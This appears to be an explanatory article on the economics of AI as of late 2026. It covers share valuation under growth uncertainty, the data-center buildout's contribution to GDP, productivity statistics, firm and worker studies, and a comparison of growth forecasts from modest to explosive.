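Uncertainty about growth makes a young company's shares more valuable. If a share pays a $1 dividend next year and investors want a 10% return, it is worth $1 / (0.10 − growth). At 4% growth, that is about $16.70. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 8%, the share is worth either $10 or $50, an average of $30, although average growth is still 4%.

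At this stage the technology is small, so its failure would hardly affect an investor's job or other shares. As more of the economy adopts it, a failure would damage both, so investors want a higher return for bearing the risk. If they want 14%, the two possible values fall to about $7 and $17, and the average price falls by 60% to about $12, even without bad news about the technology.

Pástor and Veronesi found patterns that fit their model in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in internet shares from 1992 to 2005. They argued that the rise and fall look like an obvious bubble only afterward, because people look back at the technologies that succeeded. Investors at the time could not have known which ones would succeed.

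The model does not explain every loss. WorldCom's shareholders were victims of accounting fraud, and British railway companies lost money by building competing lines between the same towns. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 also has simpler explanations, such as higher interest rates and OpenAI's flat sales. But the model implies that a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that AI had failed to raise growth.

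### What building data centers adds to GDP

Construction can raise GDP before AI makes any worker more productive, but imports cancel much of the effect. If an American company spends $100 on servers made in Taiwan, US investment and imports each rise by $100, and GDP stays the same.

Furman used the Fed's model of the US economy to estimate how much the AI buildout had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on the buildout was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, including about 90% of the spending on computers but only 10% of the spending on construction. He estimated that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and by about 0.6% after adding the extra household spending caused by higher share prices.

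Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects roughly the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). A Fed study cited in *Größer als der 70er-Ölboom* puts the contribution at 0.2 points in 2025 and 0.4 in 2026. Each estimate adds up to about 0.6% of GDP over two years, twice what Furman finds for the buildout alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the Fed raises interest rates in Furman's simulation, which reduces investment elsewhere.

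Investment elsewhere has been weak. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on commercial and industrial construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, but the economy was already close to full employment, so some of the workers and money for data centers had to come from other projects.

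This boost to growth also ends once spending stops rising. If the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, Furman expects GDP to be about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028 than it would have been without the buildout. After that, the buildout would keep adding to growth only if companies built more each year or their customers became more productive by using AI.

### The productivity figures

US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, and the government often revises them. It had just raised the second quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. The increase over a full year, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), is more reliable.

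Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But the latest yearly figure is slightly below the average since 2019, so growth has not visibly accelerated as AI has spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a review by Fed staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June. Furman, writing in November, sees small signs of an effect "if you squint", but calls them debatable.

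AI could be raising productivity by an amount that is hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. AI helps with about 6% of US working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, and workers used the saved time productively, total productivity would be about 1.5% higher. Over the nearly four years since ChatGPT came out, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss when a single revision can change a quarter's growth rate by 0.7 points.

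### Evidence from workers and firms

Studies of individual tasks find larger effects than studies of whole companies. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents. An AI assistant let them resolve about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, with no detectable effect on their pay or hours.

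*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

These studies mostly predate the coding agents behind Anthropic's growth in 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do for a company that uses it heavily. But only about 17% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, and most of those were still experimenting, according to National Mortgage News. Barr considered gradual adoption the most likely outcome and thought AI could add roughly 0.3% to 0.9% to worker productivity.

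### Growth forecasts and the data so far

| Forecast | Effect on growth | Comparison with data to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu (2024) | Productivity about 0.7% higher after ten years | Fits the national figures, but AI use is already wider than assumed |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) | 0.8 to 1.3 extra points a year for a decade | No acceleration yet |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | About 1.5 extra points a year for a decade, once adoption is wide | Adoption is not yet wide |
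| Models of full automation | Total growth of 20% to 30% a year or more | Growth is nowhere near this, and AI cannot yet do most work |

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu forecasts AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work it affects by the average cost saving on that work. He estimates that about 20% of work is exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.7%.

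The national productivity figures for 2026 don't contradict Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, but it now looks too low. AI already helps with a larger share of working hours than the 4.6% he expected companies to automate in a decade, though helping with an hour's work is less than automating it. The models have also improved greatly since the studies he used to estimate the savings.

Aghion and Bunel based their forecast on what happened after electrification and the computer boom of the 1990s, so it assumes that AI will resemble technologies that succeeded. Added to the earlier trend of 1.5% a year, their forecast and Goldman's imply productivity growth of between 2.3% and 3% a year. Actual growth was 2.1%, slightly below that range, but most of the improvement came too early for AI to have caused it.

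Models of explosive growth start from the diminishing returns to ordinary investment. If capital earns a third of income, doubling machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. If AI could do the workers' jobs, companies could in effect double both machines and workers, which would double output. They would invest some of the extra output in more machines and AI workers, and AI researchers would keep improving the technology. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and considered growth of around 30% a year plausible.

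Work that AI cannot do could slow this down considerably. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in producing something at almost no cost, but the other 20% still has to be done and takes people as many hours as before. Output per worker can then rise at most fivefold. Spread over 20 years, a fivefold rise is about 8% a year, which would be extraordinary but far below 30%.

Productivity growth of 2.1% shows that explosive growth has not begun, but is little evidence about whether it will, because these models predict nothing unusual until AI can replace most workers. An early effect might appear in research, since faster research drives the later acceleration in the models. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already seem to be speeding up research and development. But discoveries can take years to reach production, so even much faster research might hardly affect the productivity figures for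 2026.
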